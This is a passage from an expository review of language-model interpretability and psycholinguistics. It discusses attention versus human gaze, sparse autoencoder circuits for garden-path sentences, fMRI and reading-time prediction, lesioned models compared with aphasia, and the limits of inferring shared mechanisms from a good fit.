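In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) ranked words by importance in several ways and correlated each ranking with how long 12 people looked at the words, without fitting any coefficients. One ranking used attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipes connecting the layers and calculates how much can flow between the top layer and each input word. Another came from E-Z Reader, a traditional model of eye movements. The table gives the correlations for 48 sentences that people read both normally and to identify a relation stated in the sentence.

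| Ranking | Normal reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, average attention in the last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The choice of attention measure clearly affects how well a model's attention matches human gaze. Readers look longer at rare words, so a simple word-frequency count comes fairly close to attention flow in matching gaze. Training BERT on the tasks hardly changed its match with gaze.

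Brandl and colleagues then tested whether the rankings identified the words a model's answer depends on. They started with an empty sentence, added words from most to least important, and recorded how quickly a task-trained BERT model's confidence in the correct answer rose. Ranking words by rarity did worse than adding them at random, even though it matched gaze well. Relevance scores from two small networks, computed by tracing each network's output back to its input words, did better than BERT's attention flow, even though they matched gaze less well.

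A closer match with human gaze therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation. The experiment doesn't show that the two conflict, though, because on the relation task, ranking words by human gaze beat every other ranking except those from the small networks. All the rankings were also tested on BERT, so the small networks' results show whether the words they scored highest were enough for BERT to answer correctly, not whether the scores faithfully explained those networks.

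Highlighting the words people look at may not faithfully explain a classifier's answer, because people have to look at most words in order to read, while the answer may depend on very few. In the invented review "An internationally celebrated cinematographer made this dull film", a reader will probably look longest at "internationally" and "cinematographer", but a model judging whether the review is positive may rely almost entirely on "dull". Highlighting "dull" would then explain the model's answer, even though it wouldn't match the reader's gaze. If the model had instead learned that reviews mentioning cinematographers are usually positive, a faithful explanation would have to show that, even if it didn't resemble human reasoning.

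Even when people read to find an answer, their gaze only modestly indicates where it is. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcams to track people looking for answers in English, Spanish and German texts. They scored how well looking time separated the words of the answer from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaze scored about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German, while relevance scores from four transformers ranged from about 0.67 to 0.96. Gaze and marked answers ranked explanation methods in a similar order, so webcam recordings might replace some costly annotation. However, comparing explanations with either one measures their agreement with people, not their faithfulness to the model.

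## Internal features and circuits in sentence processing

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what that information is. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found a neuron in BERT that responded to the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates.

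In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for units that are easier to interpret. They studied how Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, process garden-path sentences. They concluded that these models use grammatical features alongside shallow cues, represent both readings of an ambiguous sentence at once, and do not repair or reanalyse a misreading afterwards.

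### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations collected from a language model. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make two things small together, typically

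$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous activations. Each position in $f$ is a feature, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstructed vector. Each hidden state in Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder that Hanna and Mueller used for this model has 16,384 features.

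Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, because training does not assign meanings to features. One feature in layer 4 of Pythia-70m, for instance, is active on words where a subordinate clause could end.

### From features to a circuit

Hanna and Mueller used 24 fragments like "After the politician signed the bill" (NP/Z, the "attacked" type of garden path) and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song" (NP/S, the "found" type). They measured the preferred reading by comparing the probabilities of two continuations. After "the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" starts a new clause. The measure $m$ is the probability of the comma, or of a full stop for NP/S fragments, minus the probability of "was". They dropped the "fed" type because neither continuation was likely.

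The effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when someone sets it to zero. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect from the feature's activation $a$ and the slope of $m$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = a \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and $m$ rises by 0.06 per unit, the estimate is 0.12. The slope can change as the activation falls, so they averaged it over several points between zero and $a$. In Pythia, the circuit included features with an effect above 0.1 in either direction.

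To check a circuit, they switched off the features outside it and compared the result with the full model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \text{average of } \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Here $m$ is a difference in scores before the model converts them into probabilities, and "nothing" means that all the features are off. A score of 1 is ideal, as with the earlier faithfulness scores.

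| Model | Construction | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

These scores are poor, even though the researchers left all the features in the earliest layers switched on. A faithfulness of 0.20 means that the circuit recovers a fifth of the full model's preference. At 3.48, the circuit's preference is about three and a half times the full model's, probably because the circuit lacks features that push the other way. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The circuits are best treated as lists of influential features rather than complete mechanisms.

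### Grammar and shallow cues

Most features in Pythia's circuits detect a single word. One responds to "the", which fits both readings of the sentence but still shifts the model's preference. The upper layers contain features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, and these shift the preference in the direction a linguist would expect.

Hanna and Mueller tested the grammatical features by changing them. Pythia normally prefers the misleading reading of the NP/Z fragments, but this preference reversed when they set the subject features to 2 and the object features to 0 at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed". The opposite changes reversed Pythia's usual preference for "was" in the NP/S fragments. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held on almost 16,000 further sentences, although they had found the features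 using only 48.

This is much better evidence than the labels alone that Pythia uses grammatical information. The Gemma result for NP/S is less convincing. The intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 5 in a million to 4 in a thousand and cut the probability of "was" to one in a billion. The full stop became more likely than "was", but nearly all the probability was on other words, so the intervention may have disrupted the model more than it changed its interpretation of the sentence.

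People also use cues other than grammar. In *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, Ceháková and Chromý (2023) review earlier work and note that the initial misreading depends partly on how common the verb form is and on whether the noun is a plausible object. If the same cues influenced people and Pythia in the same sentences, that would support the claim that they process those sentences similarly. It could not confirm or refute the claim that Pythia has an end-of-clause feature, because Pythia could have one even if people ignored clause boundaries.

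### Two readings at once

On the ambiguous fragments, more than half of the labelled features for each reading were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states of the verb and the noun and estimates whether the noun is the verb's object. It gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where it worked badly.

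The probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanna and Mueller also ran it on fragments with only one possible reading, such as those with "rejected" in place of "signed", and it still gave some probability to the excluded reading. Some of the apparent ambiguity may therefore be the probe's own uncertainty. They also point out that representing two readings isn't the same as recognising that they conflict, which they didn't test.

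Psycholinguists have argued for decades over whether people follow one parse or several, mostly using reading times. Timkey and colleagues found that limiting the number of parses in a network doesn't explain the size of human slowdowns, so the reading times don't settle the question. Even a firm answer about people would have no bearing on whether subject and object features are active together in Pythia.

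### Repair, reanalysis and lingering misreadings

Hanna and Mueller distinguish repair from reanalysis by what information the model uses after it reaches the disambiguating word. In repair, the model reuses the subject and object features it computed earlier. In reanalysis, it works from neutral information instead, such as which words occurred, and may compute new grammatical features from it.

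They tested this with questions. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the model had to answer "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no) or "Did the boy smile?" (yes). Pythia-70m gave the same answer to every question, so the test used only Gemma, which correctly answered 83.3 per cent of the NP/S questions and 70.9 per cent of the NP/Z questions. They then found the circuit for choosing between "Yes" and "No" and compared it with the earlier one. Of all the features in either circuit, 0 per cent appeared in both for NP/S and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z. The most influential features in the question circuits were unrelated to grammar. Some that promoted "Yes" were active on phrases such as "Of course".

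The overlap figures alone are weak evidence, because Gemma's reading circuits recovered only 7 and 23 per cent of its preferences, and two short, incomplete lists of features can easily have nothing in common. Changing the earlier features is a better test, and it barely affected Gemma's answers. The largest effects came from removing features found on the "fed" type, which raised NP/Z accuracy from 70.9 to 79.2 per cent in one case and lowered it to 60.4 per cent in another. With two questions for each of 24 sentences, those are changes of four and five answers.

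People, too, can keep a misreading after the sentence ends, as their answers about the girl and the lamb showed. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Many readers answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often settle for an interpretation that is "good enough".

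Psychologists disagree about why readers can hold on to a mistaken first reading of a sentence. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) tracked people's eyes over sentences such as "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself…". Readers slowed down at "himself", which they should do only if they have correctly made David's mother the subject. On this account, people build the right structure but fail to erase the wrong one from memory. As Ceháková and Chromý recount, Huang and Ferreira found the same slowdown even on trials where people then answered a comprehension question wrongly. But Huang and Ferreira pointed out that a reader could make David's mother the subject of "grew" without removing her as the object of "telephoned", leaving two fragments that don't fit together.

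Ceháková and Chromý ran four experiments in Czech, some using open questions instead of yes-or-no questions. Most readers reached a coherent and correct interpretation, some held several incompatible ones, and some had no coherent interpretation. Another possibility is that garden-path sentences are just hard. The review *Good enough processing* describes an experiment in which readers of these sentences also made more errors about misreadings that neither parse would produce.

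A wrong "yes" can therefore have several causes in people, and in Gemma it may come from features that favour "Yes" regardless of the sentence. Matching answers are weak evidence that people and Gemma share a mechanism. They also cannot count against Hanna and Mueller's claim, which is about the features that Gemma uses.

Hanna and Mueller suggest that people, unlike Gemma, build new grammatical representations to answer such questions. But Ceháková and Chromý cite evidence that readers of demanding Czech sentences may stop working out the structure and rely on general inference. If so, some human answers depend as little on grammar as Gemma's do.

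### The abandoned reading in later text

Besides asking questions, researchers can look for what remains of a misreading in what a model writes next. Ding (2026) did this in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, using 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. After the sentence about the deer, each model received a fragment about a nurse washing a baby. Ding compared the probability of "While the nurse washed the baby," with that of "While the nurse washed, the baby". The two differ only in the position of the comma, which determines whether the baby is the object.

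Control sentences, with and without a comma, replaced "hunted" with "slept", which can't take an object. Subtracting their effects leaves only the effect that depends on both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object. This remainder averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds that the baby is the object. It was 76 per cent of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object ("While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods").

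To find the source of the effect, Ding replaced the hidden states at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. Across nine models, this left 37 per cent of the effect. In the two largest, it left no measurable effect, although the margin of error allows for about a fifth of the original. Replacing the states of the main clause left the effect intact. When processing later text, the model evidently still uses what it computed at "the deer", before "ran" showed that the deer was not an object.

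This revises the claim that models neither repair nor reanalyse. The models do go back to their earlier grammatical information, but doing so carries the mistake forward instead of correcting it. They also adapt to the correction. The more surprising the disambiguating word was, the better they predicted the right structure in a later garden-path sentence. The states of the main clause carry that adaptation.

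Ding's results on questions agree with Hanna and Mueller's. Sentences that made a model more likely to answer "yes" did not tend to have a larger effect on later text. Both measures were reliable, so the conclusion about whether a model has "kept" a misreading depends on which one is used.

Van Gompel and colleagues (2006) also tested this effect in people, who completed such fragments aloud. People gave the verb an object in 33.6 per cent of completions after a garden path and 29.1 per cent after the version with a comma. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models that Ding tested showed the opposite pattern, but this was because of punctuation. After reading a garden-path sentence, models often wrote another one without a comma, in up to 29 per cent of completions, and these counted as having no object. When these completions were excluded, all 12 models in this test showed the human pattern,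 so the original comparison with human data would have counted against a true claim.

### What autoencoder features miss

A model may represent a parse that doesn't show up in its autoencoder features. *Priors in Time* (2025) examines Gemma-2-2b on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. When the researchers grouped words by the similarity of their autoencoder features, the groups followed the misleading parse, with "old" attached to "man". They suggest this happens because a standard autoencoder treats each word's activations as independent of the words before it.

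The alternative method in *Priors in Time* splits each hidden state into a part predictable from earlier words and a part that is new. Grouping by the predictable part gave the correct parse. In a test on 50 garden-path sentences and 50 controls such as "The sailors man the boat", similarities based on that part hardly differed between the two sets. This is a reason for caution about inferring parses from features, but it doesn't establish that Gemma uses the correct parse. The predictable part changes slowly by design, so it might look alike in both sets of sentences however Gemma parsed them, and the researchers did not intervene on these sentences.

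Circuits can also change while behaviour stays the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. They counted neurons as necessary if replacing the neurons' activations with averages removed the model's preference for "is" after "The key to the cabinet", and as sufficient if inserting the activations from "The keys to the cabinet" moved the preference to "are".

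The model learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of training, reaching an accuracy of 99.0 per cent, and its final accuracy was 94.8 per cent. Early on, two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb. By the end, a different head did this, and that head and 18 neurons accounted for most of the behaviour. The early and final versions of the model would have looked nearly identical in an experiment that compared people only with the model's choice of verb.

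This circuit is also small, which weakens the impression from Hanna and Mueller's work that grammar in these models always involves hundreds of units. But agreement is simpler than resolving a garden path, and Yao and colleagues used ordinary neurons instead of autoencoder features.

### Features as predictors of reading times

Some researchers have begun to test features directly against human data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 sorted the features into semantic, syntactic and other categories, and two people checked a sample. The researchers then condensed the semantic features of one middle layer into 50 numbers per word and added them to a regression predicting reading times.

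In the Natural Stories self-paced reading data, the semantic features raised the log-likelihood by 38.4, compared with 2.1 for the same number of randomly chosen non-semantic features. In the Provo eye-tracking data, the gains were 24.7 for gaze duration and 31.2 for total reading time. The baseline included the length and frequency of the current and previous words, position in the sentence, and surprisal based on single words and on five-word sequences. It did not include surprisal from the full context, so the semantic features may have helped only because they reflect how predictable a word is from the wider text.

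The statistics are a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues tested the gains on the same data they used to fit the regressions. On that data, 50 noise predictors should raise the log-likelihood by about 25, since twice the gain averages 50. A random baseline with 50 predictors is therefore very unlikely to gain only 2.1, and its reported p-value of 0.34 would fit about four predictors. If the regressions did have 50 extra predictors, the gain for gaze duration is what noise would produce, and the gain for Natural Stories has a p-value of about 0.009, not below 0.001 as reported. Either the regressions or the tests were not as described, and until someone clarifies which, the contrast between 38.4 and 2.1 is weak evidence.

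Even if the result were sound, autoencoder features would not be the only internal quantities that improve predictions of reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction*, the study of late-settling words, lists several others, including the energy that one kind of transformer assigns to its predictions and how far hidden states depart from a smooth path between words.

### Features as predictors of brain responses

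Guo and colleagues also predicted fMRI responses from eight people listening to stories. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, semantic features alone reached a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all the features and 0.198 for an equally large random set. When they replaced the semantic features with their averages, the predictions of brain responses got much worse. They call this activation patching, but it differs from the interventions described earlier because it measures the accuracy of a regression on brain data rather than a change in GPT-2 XL's own predictions. The reported loss of 0.14 in squared correlation is larger than the 0.092 they report for all the features, so at least one of these figures must mean something else.

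Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) ran a more careful test in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. Eight people heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, the researchers selected a few features from Gemma-2-2b and used them, along with each sentence's average surprisal, to predict responses to sentences they had held back. Features taken from the wrong sentences gave worse predictions, so not just any set of sparse numbers would do.

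In voxels that respond to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal plus features. The features helped considerably in voxels that respond more strongly to abstract or concrete content. For example, a feature for scenes and locations was associated with weaker responses in 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels. Lepori and colleagues included surprisal in their baseline, so average predictability can't explain these gains, though it could explain those in the reading-time study.

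Lepori and colleagues don't claim that Gemma uses the features that predict brain responses, and they state that their method doesn't need features to be causally relevant. For example, one of the two features selected most often in the brain's language areas is active only on the first token of a sentence. The researchers averaged each feature over the tokens, so a first-token activation of 60 becomes 6 in a sentence of ten tokens and 5 in a sentence of twelve. The average therefore encodes the number of tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a higher token count meant rarer words, which the brain does respond to. The averaging produced this useful signal, and Gemma need not compute anything like it.

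A researcher could test whether Gemma uses the scene feature by raising its activation or removing it mid-sentence and recording how the next-word probabilities change, as Hanna and Mueller did with the subject and object features. This experiment doesn't require a brain scanner, but brain data could help researchers choose which of the 32,000 features to test first.

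## What a match or a mismatch with human data can show

Choosing which features to test first is a modest use of brain data. Many studies go further and treat a match with human data as evidence for a claim about the model. The strength of that evidence depends on the assumptions a researcher must add to derive a prediction about people from the claim.

Take the claim that an attention head in GPT-2 finds the subject of a verb by matching cues. To predict reading times from it, a researcher has to assume that people find subjects in the same way, that they read more slowly when the match is harder to make (the linking hypothesis), and that some number taken from the model, such as the entropy of the head's attention, measures how hard the match was (the readout). Write $M$ for the claim about the model, $H$ for the claim that people use the same mechanism, $L$ for the linking hypothesis,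 $R$ for a valid readout and $D$ for the predicted data. The argument is then

$$(M \text{ and } H \text{ and } L \text{ and } R) \Rightarrow D.$$

If $D$ fails, at least one of the four assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't single out which one.

Attention entropy probably fails to predict human reading times in agreement attraction. People read "were" faster after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet", even if GPT-2's attention is more spread out after the plural noun, which would predict slower reading. The mismatch is more likely to come from the measure than from GPT-2 lacking a head that finds the subject, because entropy doesn't depend on which noun the head attends to most.

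Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a match with human data also shows a model to be humanlike only under a particular linking hypothesis, and that a strong fit under one hypothesis may vanish under another. Changing the readout can also affect the fit, as when switching lenses changed which layers fitted the N400 best.

### What a failed prediction refutes

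Researchers can test some of the four assumptions separately. To test $M$, they can stop the head from attending to "key" and see whether the model's preference for "was" shrinks. If it does, the head matters to agreement, regardless of the reading times. They can also test much of $R$ inside the model and $L$ on other sentences, but $H$ is the only assumption that always has to be tested with people.

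A failed prediction counts most against the assumption with the least independent support, which is rarely the claim about a component. Human data could refute $M$ only if researchers were more certain about how people find subjects than about what the head does, but they can test the head by switching it off and can't do the same with the process in people.

Some experiments are designed so that one of the assumptions doesn't matter. Surprisal can't explain the results from the German menu stories, or from the comparison of equally surprising words in garden-path and filler sentences, whatever the shape of the linking curve, as long as it rises.

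The table applies this to the four kinds of claim about a model.

| Claim | Direct test | Human result that would raise confidence | Human result that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: GPT-2 finds "was" less likely after "found the dog" than after "found that the dog" | run the model | none | none |
| Depth: the prediction of "companion" settles in the late layers | read each layer with a lens, then overwrite hidden states | slower reading of late-settling words in new texts, though this mainly shows that the depth measure isn't noise | almost none, since readers may be indifferent to depth |
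| Component: Pythia-70m uses an end-of-clause feature | change the feature and watch the output | a better fit at the ends of clauses that disappears when the feature is off | none on its own |
| Likeness: the model handles garden-path sentences as people do | none without human data | the same errors on the same sentences, where a rival mechanism predicts different ones | a clear failure after the linking hypothesis and readout have passed other tests |

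The component row has an entry in the third column only because the experiment includes an intervention. A correlation between a feature and reading times wouldn't be enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The first rung is association, the second is the effect of an intervention, and the third is what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. A fit to human data is an association, but the claim that Pythia *uses* a feature belongs at least on the second rung.

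### How much a good fit is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks that a claim of likeness is as likely to be true as false, and runs a corpus test. If the claim is true, the test will show a fit 90 per cent of the time. If it is false, the test will still show one 70 per cent of the time, because many quantities that vary from word to word predict reading times a little. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after a fit is

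$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56.$$

Suppose a sharper test produces the predicted pattern 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. Success raises the claim's probability from 50 per cent to 0.4/0.45, or 89 per cent. A true claim is less likely to pass this test than the earlier one, but passing it is much stronger evidence, because only the ratio of the two percentages matters, and that ratio is 8 to 1 here, compared with 9 to 7 before.

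A misfit on the corpus test is more informative than a fit, because it would lower the probability from 50 to 25 per cent, while a fit would raise it by only six points. Weak evidence from several fits can still add up, and ten independent fits at 9 to 7 each would give odds of about 12 to 1. Ten published fits are much weaker evidence than that, because reading studies repeatedly use the same corpora (Natural Stories, Dundee and Provo) and the same models (GPT-2 and Pythia).

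Doubt about the other assumptions makes both a fit and a failure weaker evidence. Suppose $H$, $L$ and $R$ each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, so all three hold about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Suppose also that a true claim guarantees a fit when all three hold, and that in all other cases a fit occurs by chance half the time. A fit then raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 60 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 33 per cent. If the three assumptions were certain, a failure would refute the claim.

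### Stroke lesions as an outside check

Interpretability researchers mostly judge their explanations by benchmarks or by measures internal to the model, which may not reflect how language works. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) proposes using evidence from stroke patients as an external standard. When a stroke destroys part of the brain and the patient then makes a particular kind of error, this is causal evidence about what that part did. Neurologists have collected such evidence for more than a century.

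The researchers started with data from stroke patients who had aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. In these data, 214 patients had named pictures and 184 had completed sentences. The researchers sorted each wrong answer into a category, such as semantic error ("goat" for a sheep) or phonemic error ("sheeb"). For each of 24 regions in the left hemisphere, they fitted a regression that used a patient's mix of errors to predict how much of the region the stroke had destroyed. In patients left out of the fitting, the regressions explained at most 26 per cent of the variance in damage to any region.

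Next they damaged a 13-billion-parameter language model that could also take pictures as input. They multiplied a random share of the weights in one of its 40 layers by noise, then gave the damaged model the same tests. They repeated this with different layers, shares and noise levels, and dropped versions that made almost no errors or only one kind, which left 1,987 versions for naming and 2,228 for sentences. They used the regression to predict a brain lesion from each version's mix of errors, then compared the prediction with the average of the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar.

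The predicted lesion matched these five patients better than it matched five random ones in 67.1 per cent of the naming cases and 68.3 per cent of the sentence cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The median gain in correlation was 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentences. The mean gain for naming was 0.01, so in some cases the match must have been much worse than with random patients.

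Fridriksson and colleagues conclude that human lesion data can serve as "external ground truth" for interpretability. They suggest using their method to check, for instance, a claim that certain layers encode meaning, and to decide which layers engineers can remove. They also state that the alignment between the model and the brain doesn't imply a shared mechanism or settle whether the two are organised alike. Two of them part-own companies that hold patents related to the method.

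The result is weaker than it looks, because the language model contributes only a mix of errors to the comparison. Suppose somebody made up a mix at random, with 40 per cent semantic errors, 20 per cent unrelated words and the rest correct. The regression would predict a lesion from it. The five patients with the most similar errors would tend to have roughly that lesion, because the researchers fitted the regression to these same patients. The predicted lesion would therefore also tend to match those five better than five patients chosen at random. Fridriksson and colleagues write that their method doesn't guarantee alignment, and an error mix unlike any patient's could indeed fail. But to show that the damaged model did better than a made-up mix, they would have needed to run made-up mixes through the same procedure, and they report no such control.

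The same objection applies to their finding about the brain's two language pathways. The regression predicted lesions in the ventral pathway for damaged models that made mostly semantic errors, and in the dorsal pathway for those that made mostly phonemic errors. It had learned that link from patients, so it would assign a ventral lesion to any source of semantic errors. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

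They also report that 88 of 410 patients exactly matched at least one damaged model in how many of their answers to ten test items fell into each of seven categories. The comparison ignored which item each answer belonged to. Ten answers can be divided among seven categories in only 8,008 ways, and the researchers had 7,200 damaged models.

The findings that still hold don't depend on brain data. Semantic errors were most common when the noise affected roughly layers 8 to 20, and damage to the first five layers had little effect. These results come from intervening on the model. Using the errors to predict a lesion can't add to these results, because the prediction depends only on the errors.

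Fridriksson and colleagues propose a better test that reverses the comparison, starting with each patient's errors and finding the damage to the model that best reproduces them. If patients with semantic problems consistently matched one set of layers and patients with phonological problems another, the model's layers would divide up the errors somewhat as brain regions do. Errors generated at random couldn't produce that result, because it depends on which layer causes which error.

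### Other lesion studies

*Component-Level Lesioning* includes a control of the kind that the stroke study lacks.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares targeted damage with random damage of the same size. Disabling the 2 per cent of units most closely tied to one type of aphasia made a model's conversation repetitive, minimal or empty of meaning, while disabling a random 2 per cent left it largely coherent, so the location of the damage matters. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaged models can produce every type of naming error found in aphasia, that different kinds of damage lead to different errors, and that the models can also imitate the errors of individual patients.

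A stricter test is to compare how often symptoms occur and which ones occur together. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models of about a billion parameters. They scored 112,426 of the models' outputs and 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia, for the symptoms in a clinical checklist. Every symptom appeared in the models' outputs, but at very different rates than in the human samples. The meaning was unclear in 45 per cent of the human samples and 14 per cent of the outputs. The language got stuck in repetition in 11 per cent of the human samples and 43 per cent of the outputs.

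In a subset that speech therapists had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms also tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. The exact percentages are uncertain because some of the models' repetition comes from always choosing the most probable next word, and another language model did most of the scoring. The overall difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared the models only with people telling stories.

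Stroke patients and damaged models also differ in how long they have had to adapt. The patients in the stroke study had chronic damage, whereas the models were tested without retraining. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches of why this matters. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

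With the clinical checklist, Roll and colleagues could still show that damage to attention and damage to the MLPs cause different problems, which a single accuracy score would have hidden. They used categories from human data to describe the model's failures, and got their evidence about its parts from the interventions.

### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Even a perfect match with human behaviour would not show that a model processes text the way people do, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) illustrate it with two clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening the microchip clock would not reveal how the clockwork one works.

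Guest and Martin argue that researchers often reason in the wrong direction. If a model does what people do, its results should correlate with human data. Inferring from such a correlation that the model does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is valid, however, to infer from a missing correlation that the model doesn't do what people do. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies the same reasoning to language models.

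They also complain that researchers rarely accept the valid inference. When an image classifier mistakes a subtly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, researchers tend to propose better training and keep the idea that the classifier is humanlike. Reading researchers responded similarly when larger language models fit reading times less well. They proposed that the models have too much knowledge or memory, or that the humanlike predictions are in an earlier layer. Any of these explanations may be right, but if researchers keep the claim that a model is humanlike whether the fit is good or bad, the fit hasn't tested that claim.

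The reply to the charge of fallacy is that scientists seldom offer a fit as proof. A fit can make a claim more probable without entailing it, as in the example with 90 and 70 per cent, and Guest and Martin say they don't want to apply deductive rules to inductive problems. Their clocks also behave identically only in ordinary conditions. If both are left alone for a month, the clockwork one will stop while the other keeps going. An experimenter who knows how the two mechanisms differ can look for conditions in which the clocks behave differently. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) adds that psychologists can accept multiple realizability and still learn from neural networks.

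Another reply is to set mechanisms aside. Shah and Varma (2025) argued in *The potential* that a model whose performance matches people's is good enough for predicting their behaviour, and that prediction matters more than explanation. That is right for somebody who wants to estimate how hard a text will be to read. But the argument does not support claims about the model's internals, and Shah and colleagues (2026) hold that fit alone is not enough for explanation.

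### Several explanations of one network

Examining the model's internals doesn't entirely remove the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found active spots related to the people's emotions because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, and a probe can partly distinguish positive from negative reviews.

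Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations, but a deeper problem is identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits it and no other. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail to be identifiable. Outputs and activations may be compatible with many explanations, which researchers can reduce by restricting what counts as an explanation. Or the network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, so that different interventions support different circuits. The remedy in that case is to use more targeted interventions.

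When two circuits explain a model's choice of verb equally well and only one resembles the human process, the resemblance is no reason to think that the model relies more on that circuit, unless there is separate evidence that models work like people. Whether they do is usually the point in dispute.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, report a more hopeful result. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy was little help in telling the procedures apart. Their method compares how easily the internal vectors of one network convert into those of another. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting procedures scored 0.43 with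 one another on average and 0.01 with the counting ones.

Internal evidence can therefore distinguish between mechanisms that behaviour can't. The method is hard to apply to people because it needs the complete internal vectors of both systems, and many altered versions of each in which the researcher has changed only the parts that don't matter.

### The right direction and the wrong errors

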